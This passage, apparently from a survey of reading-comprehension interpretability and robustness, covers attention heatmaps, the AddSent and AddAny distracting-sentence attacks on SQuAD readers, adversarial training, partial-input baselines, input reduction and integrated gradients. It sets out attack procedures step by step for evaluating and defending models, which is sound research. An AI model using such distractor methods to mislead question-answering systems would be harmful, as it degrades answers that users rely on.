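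Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one at a time until the model's decision changed, starting with either the highest weights or those with the highest gradients. In every network that mixed neighbouring words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Networks without such mixing needed far fewer removals overall, and in them the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Recurrent layers seem to spread the same information over many positions, so that no single position is essential.

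These results strengthen the case against reading heatmaps as rankings of importance, because attention often failed even the easier test. However, they come from text classification, where evidence is often repeated. A question from the CNN dataset may depend on one sentence, so removing the attention weights on that sentence could have a larger effect.

Some researchers responded by changing the attention mechanism, for instance by forcing most weights to zero or accounting for the length of each weighted vector. Others doubted this was worth the effort. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers should care whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure a word's influence already exist.

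### Attention in current language models

Today's language models have many attention heads in each of many layers, so they have no single heatmap to read. A common shortcut is to average the weights over all heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tested this by deleting parts of the context and measuring how much less probable the model's response became. Average attention predicted these effects quite well for some models but poorly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, when that model read a football report and said that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards, the highest average weight fell on a seemingly arbitrary piece of the text.

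Their own method, AT2, gives each head h a coefficient θ and scores a piece of context s by a weighted sum:

score(s) = Σ θ(h) × attention from head h to s

AT2 is a linear model with attention weights as its features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned its coefficients from 2,000 examples, with 32 random deletions for each. AT2 then did about as well on new examples as methods that need many deletions for every response, on tasks that included summarising news and answering questions from HotpotQA. The attention weights evidently contain information about which context the language model used, but it took deletions to find out which heads to rely on.

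Other recent experiments also suggest that the attention a word receives can differ from how much the model uses it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models told not to use a certain word. When the word would have been very likely without the instruction, the average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 if the model used it anyway and 0.012 if the model complied. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16% to 24% in small language models. They found no consistent improvement in the models' use of context, and concluded that these words matter through what the model computes at their positions, not through the attention they receive. This evidence is limited because they confirmed the increase only over a distance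 of five tokens (words or parts of words), while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

They also changed all heads equally. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, by contrast, an intervention that included more attention from a few selected heads did change whether a model answered from the passage. The two results are compatible if only some heads carry the relevant information. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then need to check by ablation.

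Ablation also has a limit when a model already knows the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage stating that a certain command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this fact in training, deleting the passage changes nothing, so the passage scores close to zero even though it supports the answer. The low score correctly shows that the model didn't need the passage, but it misleads a user who wants to know where to check the answer. SQuAD passages come from Wikipedia, which is also common training text for language models, so the problem could easily arise if someone repeated these tests with a current model. It was much less of a concern for the CNN readers of 2015 and 2016, because the markers hid the names that a network might have remembered.

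## Distracting sentences added to SQuAD passages

Weissenborn and colleagues suspected that SQuAD readers mostly look for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. If so, adding a sentence with both to the passage should mislead them, even if the sentence is about something else. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this on sixteen published systems. Their main test uses only a system's answers, so they could run it on the linear model as well as on neural readers.

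### From a question to a misleading sentence

In one SQuAD passage, Peyton Manning plays in a Super Bowl at 39, breaking the age record held by John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" An ensemble of BiDAF networks correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The ensemble changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

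Their procedure, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps:

1. **Change the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest suitable word by GloVe vector. Judging by the finished sentence, 38 became 37, "Super" became "Champ" and XXXIII became XXXIV.
2. **Invent an answer.** The program sorts the right answer into one of 26 types, each with a fixed fake answer. For people, it is Jeff Dean.
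3. **Make a statement.** About 50 hand-written rules combine the changed question and the fake answer. Here the result would be something like "The name of the quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV is Jeff Dean".
4. **Correct it.** Five workers each edit the statement, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the right answer. The jersey number presumably comes from one of the editors.

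AddSent tries every approved version on the system and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. If the program cannot change any word, or the workers approve nothing, the passage stays unchanged.

The first step is meant to keep the original answer correct. The new sentence is about a different game, so it has no bearing on who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang checked 100 sentences that had made the BiDAF ensemble answer incorrectly and found only one that contradicted the right answer. That contradiction arose because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Others were merely strange, such as one about an Alaskan archipelago made up almost entirely of hamsters.

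Researchers had already fooled image classifiers with changes too small for people to see, because those networks were too sensitive to differences that don't matter. The SQuAD readers had the opposite fault, which Jia and Liang call overstability. The readers treated a sentence about another person and another game as if it answered the question.

### Attacks with less and more access to the system

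AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random, without running the system being tested, so every system gets the same sentence for a given question.

AddAny needs much more access to the system, and the words it adds don't have to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time. For each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most reduces the system's expected F1. This is the average F1 of all possible answers, weighted by the probabilities the system gives them. Suppose a system gives the right answer, "Prague", a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer, "Gospić", 0.1. If a new word lowers the probability of "Prague" to 0.7, the system still returns "Prague" and its ordinary F1 is still 1. But its expected F1 has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, which shows that the word helped the attack.

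The paper illustrates the search with a five-word example for a question about the city Tesla moved to in 1880. The words start as "spring attention income getting reached" and end as "tesla move move other george", at which point the system answers "george". With ten positions and a ten-word question, one pass takes 300 trials, and the search may need several passes and several starting points. A variant called AddCommon tries only common words, without adding words from the question.

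### Sixteen systems and a group of people

Jia and Liang used 1,000 random questions from the SQuAD development set. They ran all four attacks on two kinds of network, with these F1 scores:

| System | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
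| BiDAF ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |

AddSent lowered the average F1 of these four systems from 75.7 to 31.3, and AddAny lowered it to 6.7. Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve systems they had not used in developing it. Over all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The Mnemonic Reader network scored highest under attack, with an F1 of 46.6.

The AddAny sequences worked mainly against the network used to find them. Those found by searching against the single BiDAF network lowered its F1 to 4.8 but left the BiDAF ensemble at 46.4 and the single Match-LSTM at 58.4. The AddSent sentences chosen against BiDAF also worked on other systems, lowering the single Match-LSTM's F1 to 32.7. AddSent therefore seems to exploit a weakness that the systems share.

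People answered the same questions, with three workers voting on each. Their F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. The AddSent score overstates how vulnerable people are, because it counts the worst result over up to five versions of a passage, and each version is another chance to make a mistake. If each group of workers had a 92.6% chance of answering correctly, and their mistakes were independent, all five groups would be right only 68% of the time even with unchanged passages. AddOneSent, the fairer comparison, lowered F1 by 3.4 points for people and by an average of 28.8 points for the sixteen systems.

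### The linear model lost just as much

One of the sixteen systems was the linear model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for SQuAD. It had less to lose than the networks, so the fair comparison is the share of its original F1 that it lost. These are the results, with the averages for the 15 networks calculated from the published scores:

| | Original F1 | AddSent | Share lost | AddOneSent | Share lost |
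|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 50.4 | 23.2 | 54% | 30.4 | 40% |
| Average of 15 networks | 77.1 | 37.2 | 52% | 47.7 | 38% |

The linear model was brittle too. Under AddSent, six of the networks lost a larger share of their score than it did, and nine lost a smaller share. The comparison may even make the linear model look more robust than it is, because it did best on questions whose grammar closely matches the passage. Such questions are probably also harder to attack, since the original text strongly supports the right answer.

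The linear model's mistakes are easier to explain, though, because its weights show why the fake answer scored higher. With a neural network, the test shows only that the answer changed.

### What the wrong answers reveal about shared words

When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four networks took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in 27.3% of such cases, which confirms that most of their errors were ordinary slips.

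Under attack, the BiDAF ensemble's answer was more likely to stay correct when the question and the original passage had a run of words in common. They shared a sequence of four words in 41.5% of the successes and 21.0% of the failures. The answer was also more likely to stay correct when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, so the sentence it adds may have few words in common with a short question. Chen concludes that these readers depend strongly on words that occur in both the question and the passage.

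Shared words are not the only cause, however. An AddSent sentence also contains a phrase of the type the question asks for, often copies the question's grammar, and always comes at the end of the passage. Because these features are added together, the results don't show how much each one matters. AddCommon takes no words from the question, yet it lowered average F1 to 46.1. In 5.0% of the single BiDAF network's failures, the predicted answer was longer than any reference answer in the development set. Jia and Liang explain that the added sentence can change where the predicted answer ends without changing where it starts, much as in the example where the whole sentence about the Broncos and the Panthers scored highest.

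The test also doesn't show where in a network the mistake occurs. AddSent picks replacement names with similar GloVe vectors, and BiDAF starts from GloVe vectors. The network may therefore barely distinguish XXXIII from XXXIV at its first layer, or it may distinguish them there but give the difference too little weight in later layers. Either would produce the answer "Jeff Dean". Similar vectors can't fully explain the errors, because the linear model has no word vectors and its score fell about as much. Tracing an answer back to individual words gives more detail, and Mudrakarta and colleagues later used such attributions to predict which attacks would succeed.

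SQuAD does little to train readers to check such details, since every question is supposed to have an answer in the passage. Wang and Bansal point out in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) that training rarely penalises a reader for choosing a sentence just because it resembles the question.

### Training on misleading sentences

An obvious remedy is to include misleading sentences in training. Jia and Liang generated one for each training question, skipping the human corrections because of their cost, and trained BiDAF on the original and altered passages together. They then tested it on AddSent and on AddSentMod, which puts the sentence at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean.

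| Test | F1, original training | F1, with misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The protection almost disappeared under AddSentMod. BiDAF had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers, which is much easier than learning to check whether a sentence answers the question.

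Wang and Bansal removed both shortcuts with AddSentDiverse, which inserts the sentence at a random place and takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer. They trained an extended BiDAF with ELMo vectors, using altered passages for a fifth of the training data. The columns below show F1 after three kinds of training.

| Test | Original SQuAD | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
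|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| AddSent, at the end | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| At the beginning | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| At a random place | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| AddSentMod | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

Varying the position of the misleading sentence accounted for most of the improvement. With random positions but the usual fake answers, F1 on AddSentMod was already 73.7. When the misleading sentence was always sixth in the training passages, the network scored 77.7 on test passages that had it at the end and 64.4 on those that had it at the beginning. Many SQuAD paragraphs have only five or six sentences, so the sixth is often near the end.

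Wang and Bansal also gave the network two hand-designed inputs for each word, which mark whether the other text contains a synonym or an antonym of it. After ordinary training, these inputs raised F1 under AddSent only from 42.5 to 44.6. After training with AddSentDiverse, the network with these inputs reached 78.9 F1 under AddSent, and its score on original passages recovered to 84.5. Wang and Bansal attribute the small gain after ordinary training to the original data having too few misleading sentences for a network to learn how to use the inputs.

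This training carried over to new positions and new fake answers, but all the tests changed the question in the same way. The synonyms and antonyms came from WordNet, the source of AddSent's antonyms, so the inputs may suit this attack unusually well. The tests also added only one misleading sentence to each passage. *Power in Numbers* (2024) describes training and testing a small pretrained network with up to five such sentences, and recommends training with four.

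Other researchers made small changes to the word vectors during training instead of adding sentences. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that this improved ordinary scores but did not defend against AddSent. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reported a gain of about 5 F1 points on AddSent and AddOneSent.

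Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, sees a dilemma in using distracting sentences to guide research. If developers know how the sentences are made, they can train on similar ones and do well without solving the wider problem. If they don't know, the range of possible sentences is too large to prepare for. SQuAD 2.0, which Jia helped create, added unanswerable questions to force readers to check whether the passage supports an answer. Those questions also stopped being very difficult once readers could train on them.

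### Later pretrained readers

Jia's dissertation gives results on the same test for newer readers, including versions of the Alibaba and Microsoft systems that made headlines in January 2018.

| Reader | Original F1 | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| R-NET+ ensemble (Microsoft) | 87.4 | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| SLQA ensemble (Alibaba) | 87.9 | 54.8 | 64.2 |
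| BERT ensemble | 91.5 | 61.1 | 70.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

Under AddSent, the BERT ensemble lost a third of its F1 and the BiDAF ensemble lost more than half. BERT was within about a point of people on the original passages but more than 18 points behind under either attack, each of which adds a single sentence to the passage.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. BERT's F1 under AddSent is 39.2 in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) and 65.7 in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023). This may be because some researchers average over the approved sentences instead of taking the worst result. Comparisons within a single paper are safer. The 2020 paper's reader, which explicitly matches parts of the question to parts of the passage, scored 50.5 under AddSent, 11.3 points above BERT, but 3.3 points below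 it on original passages. In the 2023 paper, DeBERTa, a larger and newer pretrained network, scored 86.5 under AddSent.

Pretrained networks also seem to resist AddAny, but the evidence is weak. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) found that exact match for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, fell from 85.8% to 61.5% under AddSent but only to 77.3% under AddAny. But the AddAny sequences came from searches against older readers and had never transferred well to other models. A new search against RoBERTa might have lowered its score much further.

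### Irrelevant text and current language models

Recent studies add irrelevant text to the input of general language models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested several models on eleven datasets, including MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without added text, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a text that another model had written to resemble the question. As with AddSent, text that resembled the question lowered scores more than random text did, but the difference varied between models. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0 to 69.0 with a random document and to 67.2 with a similar text.

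Newer models can do much better, at least on some tasks. *QMFOL* (2026) adds up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems. GPT-5.4's score fell from 68.1% to 54.7% with step-by-step reasoning off, but only from 98.1% to 96.4% with reasoning set to high. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 99.7% to 98.8%. But Lee and colleagues found that accuracy declined as models reasoned longer about inputs with distracting text. The studies use different models and tasks, so it is unclear how much reasoning helps a model ignore distracting text when answering questions about a passage.

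Some recent tests also lack Jia and Liang's safeguard, which was to add only sentences that don't contradict the right answer. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model has to retrieve a number from a long text. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when the added sentences gave numbers with a different label, such as "backup code", but fell almost to zero when they were 20 or more copies of the original sentence with only the number changed. Those copies contradict the right answer, and a person would have no obvious way to choose among them either. The model's success with the differently labelled numbers is more informative, because those sentences left the right answer unchanged.

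*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell even when the added text was only blank space. This matters little for AddSent, which adds a single sentence, but it makes it harder to tell whether length or content lowers accuracy in studies that add whole documents.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the effect inside five open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. In one example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the pre-softmax score of "Berlin" as the next word by 1.1. This cuts its odds against a word with an unchanged score to about a third of what they were. The researchers traced part of such losses to a small set of attention heads. When irrelevant text is present, these heads shift some of their attention to it and add to the scores of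 its words. They also add less to the score of the right answer, mainly because they pass on less information from the question.

To check that these heads matter, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of them in each model from attending to the added text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, averaged over four tasks, and mostly preserved the benefit of helpful text. The result connects the wrong answers to particular components, which Jia and Liang's scores could not do. But the irrelevant text in these experiments did not resemble the question or contain a competing answer, so the same heads may not explain why a reader would choose Jeff Dean over John Elway.

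## Which words the neural readers relied on

A distracting sentence can show that a reader's answer is fragile, but not which words in the question the answer depended on. Four studies from 2018 looked for those words. Three removed part of the input and checked what the reader could still do. The fourth kept the question whole, scored each word, and used the scores to build misleading questions.

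### Readers trained on the question or the passage alone

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained existing networks on data in which either the question or the passage was uninformative. For a passage-only reader, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. For a question-only reader, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them, so that the reader could still select one. A good score under these conditions means that a reader can answer the dataset's questions without combining question and passage, which is the skill the dataset should test.

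The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy in percent for the rest. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story. The question is the next sentence with one word removed, and the model chooses the missing word from ten candidates.

| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
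| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On the Children's Book Test, the network did better without the story when the missing word was a verb or preposition, presumably because the rest of the sentence usually determines which preposition fits. Part of the input was also often sufficient on bAbI, which uses artificial stories. A network given only the passage, without the question, got more than half of the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. On the task with two supporting statements, it scored 86%, compared with 100% for the same network with full input. On the task with three, it scored 60%, compared with 39% with full input. Jain and Wallace later used both tasks to test attention.

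Who-did-What has only about 3.5 candidates per question, but its designers removed questions that a reader could answer by picking the first or most frequent name. A reader given only the passage still got 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that networks memorise facts about particular people, which the CNN data prevents by replacing names with markers. On CNN, the passage-only score of 38.3% is close to the 39.3% that Hermann and colleagues got by choosing the most frequent name, so frequency may explain most of the passage-only score.

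Kaushik and Lipton conclude that CNN and SQuAD are better constructed than the other datasets they tested. On SQuAD, the question-only reader did no better than random guessing. But Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, cite this conclusion about SQuAD as an example of a risky inference, because a trivial pattern across the question and passage may give away the answer even when neither is useful alone.

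One experiment used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a system decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A code letter was added to each sentence so that the two letters together gave the answer. For example, A with B meant "follows", A with F "contradicts" and A with D "neither". A network that receives only one sentence can do no better than guess, but one that receives both can score 100% from the letters alone. Unmodified SNLI also contains patterns that span both sentences. A BERT classifier given only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. In the training examples, children near cameras tend to smile, so adding the noun "camera" was enough for the classifier to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction.

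A good score on partial input proves that a cue exists, but not that a model given the full input relies on it (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). To find out whether the model uses the cue, researchers have to change the full model's input, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) does.

### The first two words of a question

Weissenborn and colleagues described a shortcut for SQuAD, which is to choose a phrase of the right type near words from the question. The shortcut requires the passage and a little of the question, so testing a model with only one of the two would not reveal it. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, therefore gave BiDAF the whole passage but only the beginning of each question. For a question asking when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, BiDAF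 returned the correct answer, "November 2014", from the passage and the word "When".

On SQuAD, BiDAF's F1 was 77.2 when it was given full questions, which average about 12 words. Its F1 fell to 44.6 with only the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with the first one. Sugawara and colleagues also looked for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. That sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of SQuAD questions. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others.

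They called a question hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only two of its words and the answer was not in the sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions met both conditions, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2. They also examined a small sample by hand, with only 22 easy and 23 hard questions. They judged that matching words was enough for 59.1% of the easy questions and 21.7% of the hard ones, and that 22.7% of the easy questions and 47.8% of the hard ones needed background knowledge.

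Part of the drop on hard questions follows from how Sugawara and colleagues chose them. This is clearest on MCTest, where they used another network, the Gated-Attention Reader, which scored 4.3% on the hard questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Across all MCTest questions, it scored 34.3% with the full question and 33.9% with only two words of it, so it made little use of the question. Choosing questions it missed with two words therefore mostly meant choosing ones it would miss even with the full question. The effect should be smaller on SQuAD, where BiDAF does much better with the full question than with two words.

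### Deleting a question word by word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened questions by a different rule, called input reduction. They gave each word a leave-one-out score, which is how much the probability of the reader's original answer falls when that word is removed. They deleted the lowest-scoring word, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for as long as the reader returned exactly the same span. To save time, they estimated the scores from gradients, which led to the same deletions as the exact calculation. They also followed up to five alternatives at each step to look for the shortest possible question.

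In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, but Tesla uses the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The DrQA reader correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction removed every word of the question except "did", the reader gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

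Feng and colleagues list every step for another question. According to the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The last column gives the product of the probabilities of the answer's first and last words.

| Question | Start | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
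| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

When words are removed from the question one at a time, "Broncos" is removed first, although without it nobody could tell which team the question is about. The neural reader's confidence hardly changes until "Where" is removed, and even then its answer stays the same.

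The shortened SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words. Feng and colleagues tested people on 200 questions that the neural reader had answered correctly. People's F1 was 80.6 with the full questions and 31.7 with the shortened ones. They preferred the shortened question to random words from the same original question only 53.7% of the time.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a reader for giving the right answer a high probability, and never for being undecided about a question that makes no sense. Their remedy is to continue training with an objective that includes the fragments x̃ as well as the normal questions x:

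maximise Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

Here f(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x. H is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is largest when the probability is spread evenly. For two possible answers, H is 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The constant λ sets the weight given to entropy on fragments.

After this training, the reader scored about as well on normal questions as before (78.0, compared with 77.4). The average fragment grew to 5.0 words, and people's F1 on the fragments rose to 51.6. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened questions did not have this effect.

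In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the procedure with the pretrained networks BERT and XLNet. SQuAD questions still shrank to an average of 2.3 and 2.7 words, respectively, and BERT was more confident about the fragment than about the full question in 85% of cases. They also trained BERT separately on six datasets using a simplified version of the remedy. Average F1 fell by 2.7 points on other datasets and by 0.6 points on SQuAD passages with distracting sentences.

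Longpre and colleagues doubt that the fragments are merely a symptom of poor training data. When they gave a reader trained on one dataset the fragments from a reader trained on another, the fragments closed 46.6% of the performance gap between random words and full questions. The fragments apparently contain information that networks can use but people can't. The remedy makes the fragments easier for people to read, but it hasn't been shown to make a neural reader rely on better evidence.

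### Integrated gradients

Attribution scores the words of a question without deleting them. For an input x with entries x₁, x₂ and so on, and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated gradient of entry i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, such as the probability of an answer. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. The integral averages the gradient along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the entry's total change.

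In a linear model, F(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient for xᵢ is the weight wᵢ everywhere. The average is therefore wᵢ too, and

IGᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

This is the weight times the change in input. Researchers can read this quantity directly from a linear classifier over features, as in the table for "gravity" and "graupel", but for a neural reader they have to compute it from many gradients.

A product, F = x₁ × x₂, is the simplest case that a linear model cannot represent. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the input is (α, 2α).

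- The gradient for x₁ is x₂, or 2α. Its average is 1, and x₁ changes by 1, so x₁ receives 1 × 1 = 1.
- The gradient for x₂ is x₁, or α. Its average is 1/2, and x₂ changes by 2, so x₂ receives 2 × 1/2 = 1.

The two attributions add up to 2, the change in F. In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a number of points. With 20 equal steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, the attribution for each input is 1.05, which is 5% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough for most networks. A word's score is the sum of the attributions for all the numbers in its vector.

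### Ignored words in questions about pictures and tables

Mudrakarta and colleagues applied integrated gradients to networks that answer questions about pictures, tables and passages. Their baseline was an empty question with the picture, table or passage unchanged. The attributions therefore divide the change in probability caused by the question among its words. They skipped any picture question for which the network gave the same answer to an empty question, since there was no change of answer to explain.

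In the picture network from the earlier "spherical" bricks example, general words such as "what", "how" and "many" received the most attribution, and nouns often received very little. When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. It kept 44.3% with no words at all, so much of that remaining accuracy did not depend on the question's words. A more telling experiment replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually received little attribution, such as "tweet" or "childhood". Of the answers that had been right, 75.6% stayed the same.

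Neural Programmer answers questions about tables by turning each question into a series of operations, much like a database query. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it selected the operation "first", which takes the top row. Attribution traced this choice largely to the word "gold" and a signal for matching column names. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations by rank. On altered versions of the tables, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

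Both systems also reacted to words that should make no difference. Mudrakarta and colleagues built empty phrases, such as "in not a lot of words", from words with high attributions. They compared these with phrases like "tell me" or "please answer", whose words had low attributions. In the table, an answer counts only if it stays right with every phrase in the group.

| Questions | Pictures, accuracy (%) | Tables, accuracy (%) |
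|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | 33.5 |
| With phrases of low-attribution words | 46.9 | 27.1 |
| With phrases of high-attribution words | 19.0 | 3.3 |

The comparison for tables is uneven because the last row uses four phrases and the row above uses two. But the difference also holds for single phrases. When placed before the question, each of the four lowered accuracy on tables to between 15.6% and 23.5%, while neither of the other two lowered it below 31%. The attributions evidently identified words that influence these systems.

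Readers of passages can be just as insensitive to a changed question. In an example from *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), a reader was asked which city in America was the largest in the 1790s. It still answered "New York" when "Canada" replaced "America". The paper suggests that similar word vectors are a cause, and they may also explain some of the AddSent errors.

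### Predicting which distracting sentences work

For questions about passages, Mudrakarta and colleagues studied QANet and the AddSent sentences of Jia and Liang. One question asks whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV. Adding a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" to the passage changed the answer. Attribution showed that "Super", the word that distinguishes the two games, counted for little even before the sentence was added, which the attack alone could not have shown.

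They then collected 1,000 cases that QANet had originally answered correctly. The added sentence changed the answer in 508 of them. The attack succeeded 37% of the time when a noun or adjective with high attribution was missing from the added sentence, and 60% of the time otherwise. These figures imply groups of about 400 and 600 cases, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The attributions came from the original passages, so they predicted QANet's behaviour on text it had not yet received. They may not fully explain the gap, however, because a sentence that keeps the important words probably also keeps more of the question's words overall, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

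Mudrakarta and colleagues also made some failed attacks succeed. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" to the passage had no effect, but the attack worked after they changed "Bracco" to "Melfi". In three of the five examples they give, they also moved the new sentence to the start of the passage, which may have helped.

### Inputs unlike the training data

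A reader trained on whole questions has not been trained on questions cut down to a single word such as "did". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with the example of a network trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a decision, a researcher replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the outputs. The symbol never occurred in training, so the network's output for it depends largely on random starting values and design choices. The explanation then depends on them too, although people expect it to reflect what the network learned from data.

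This weakens any conclusion from the Tesla example about how the reader uses "did" in a full question. But the response to fragments is not arbitrary. Longpre and colleagues found that two networks trained from different random settings produced fragments that overlapped by 57.1% on average, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions.

Hase and colleagues recommend adding shortened texts to the training data, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six text classification datasets. Each shortened text keeps the label of the full text, so the network learns to answer from fragments. Feng and colleagues train the network to be uncertain about fragments, so the two methods can't both be applied to the same fragments. Kaushik and Lipton avoid the problem by training on the altered data from the start, but their passage-only reader is then a different network from the one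 whose answers need explaining.

Another option is to replace words with sensible alternatives. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) argues that masking words often turns a reading comprehension question into nonsense, and that nobody has firm expectations about how a reader should respond to it. The paper therefore judges attributions by whether they match how a reader behaves when the input is changed realistically. One reader correctly answered that two films were both documentaries, but its answers to altered versions suggested that it had not relied on both being documentaries.

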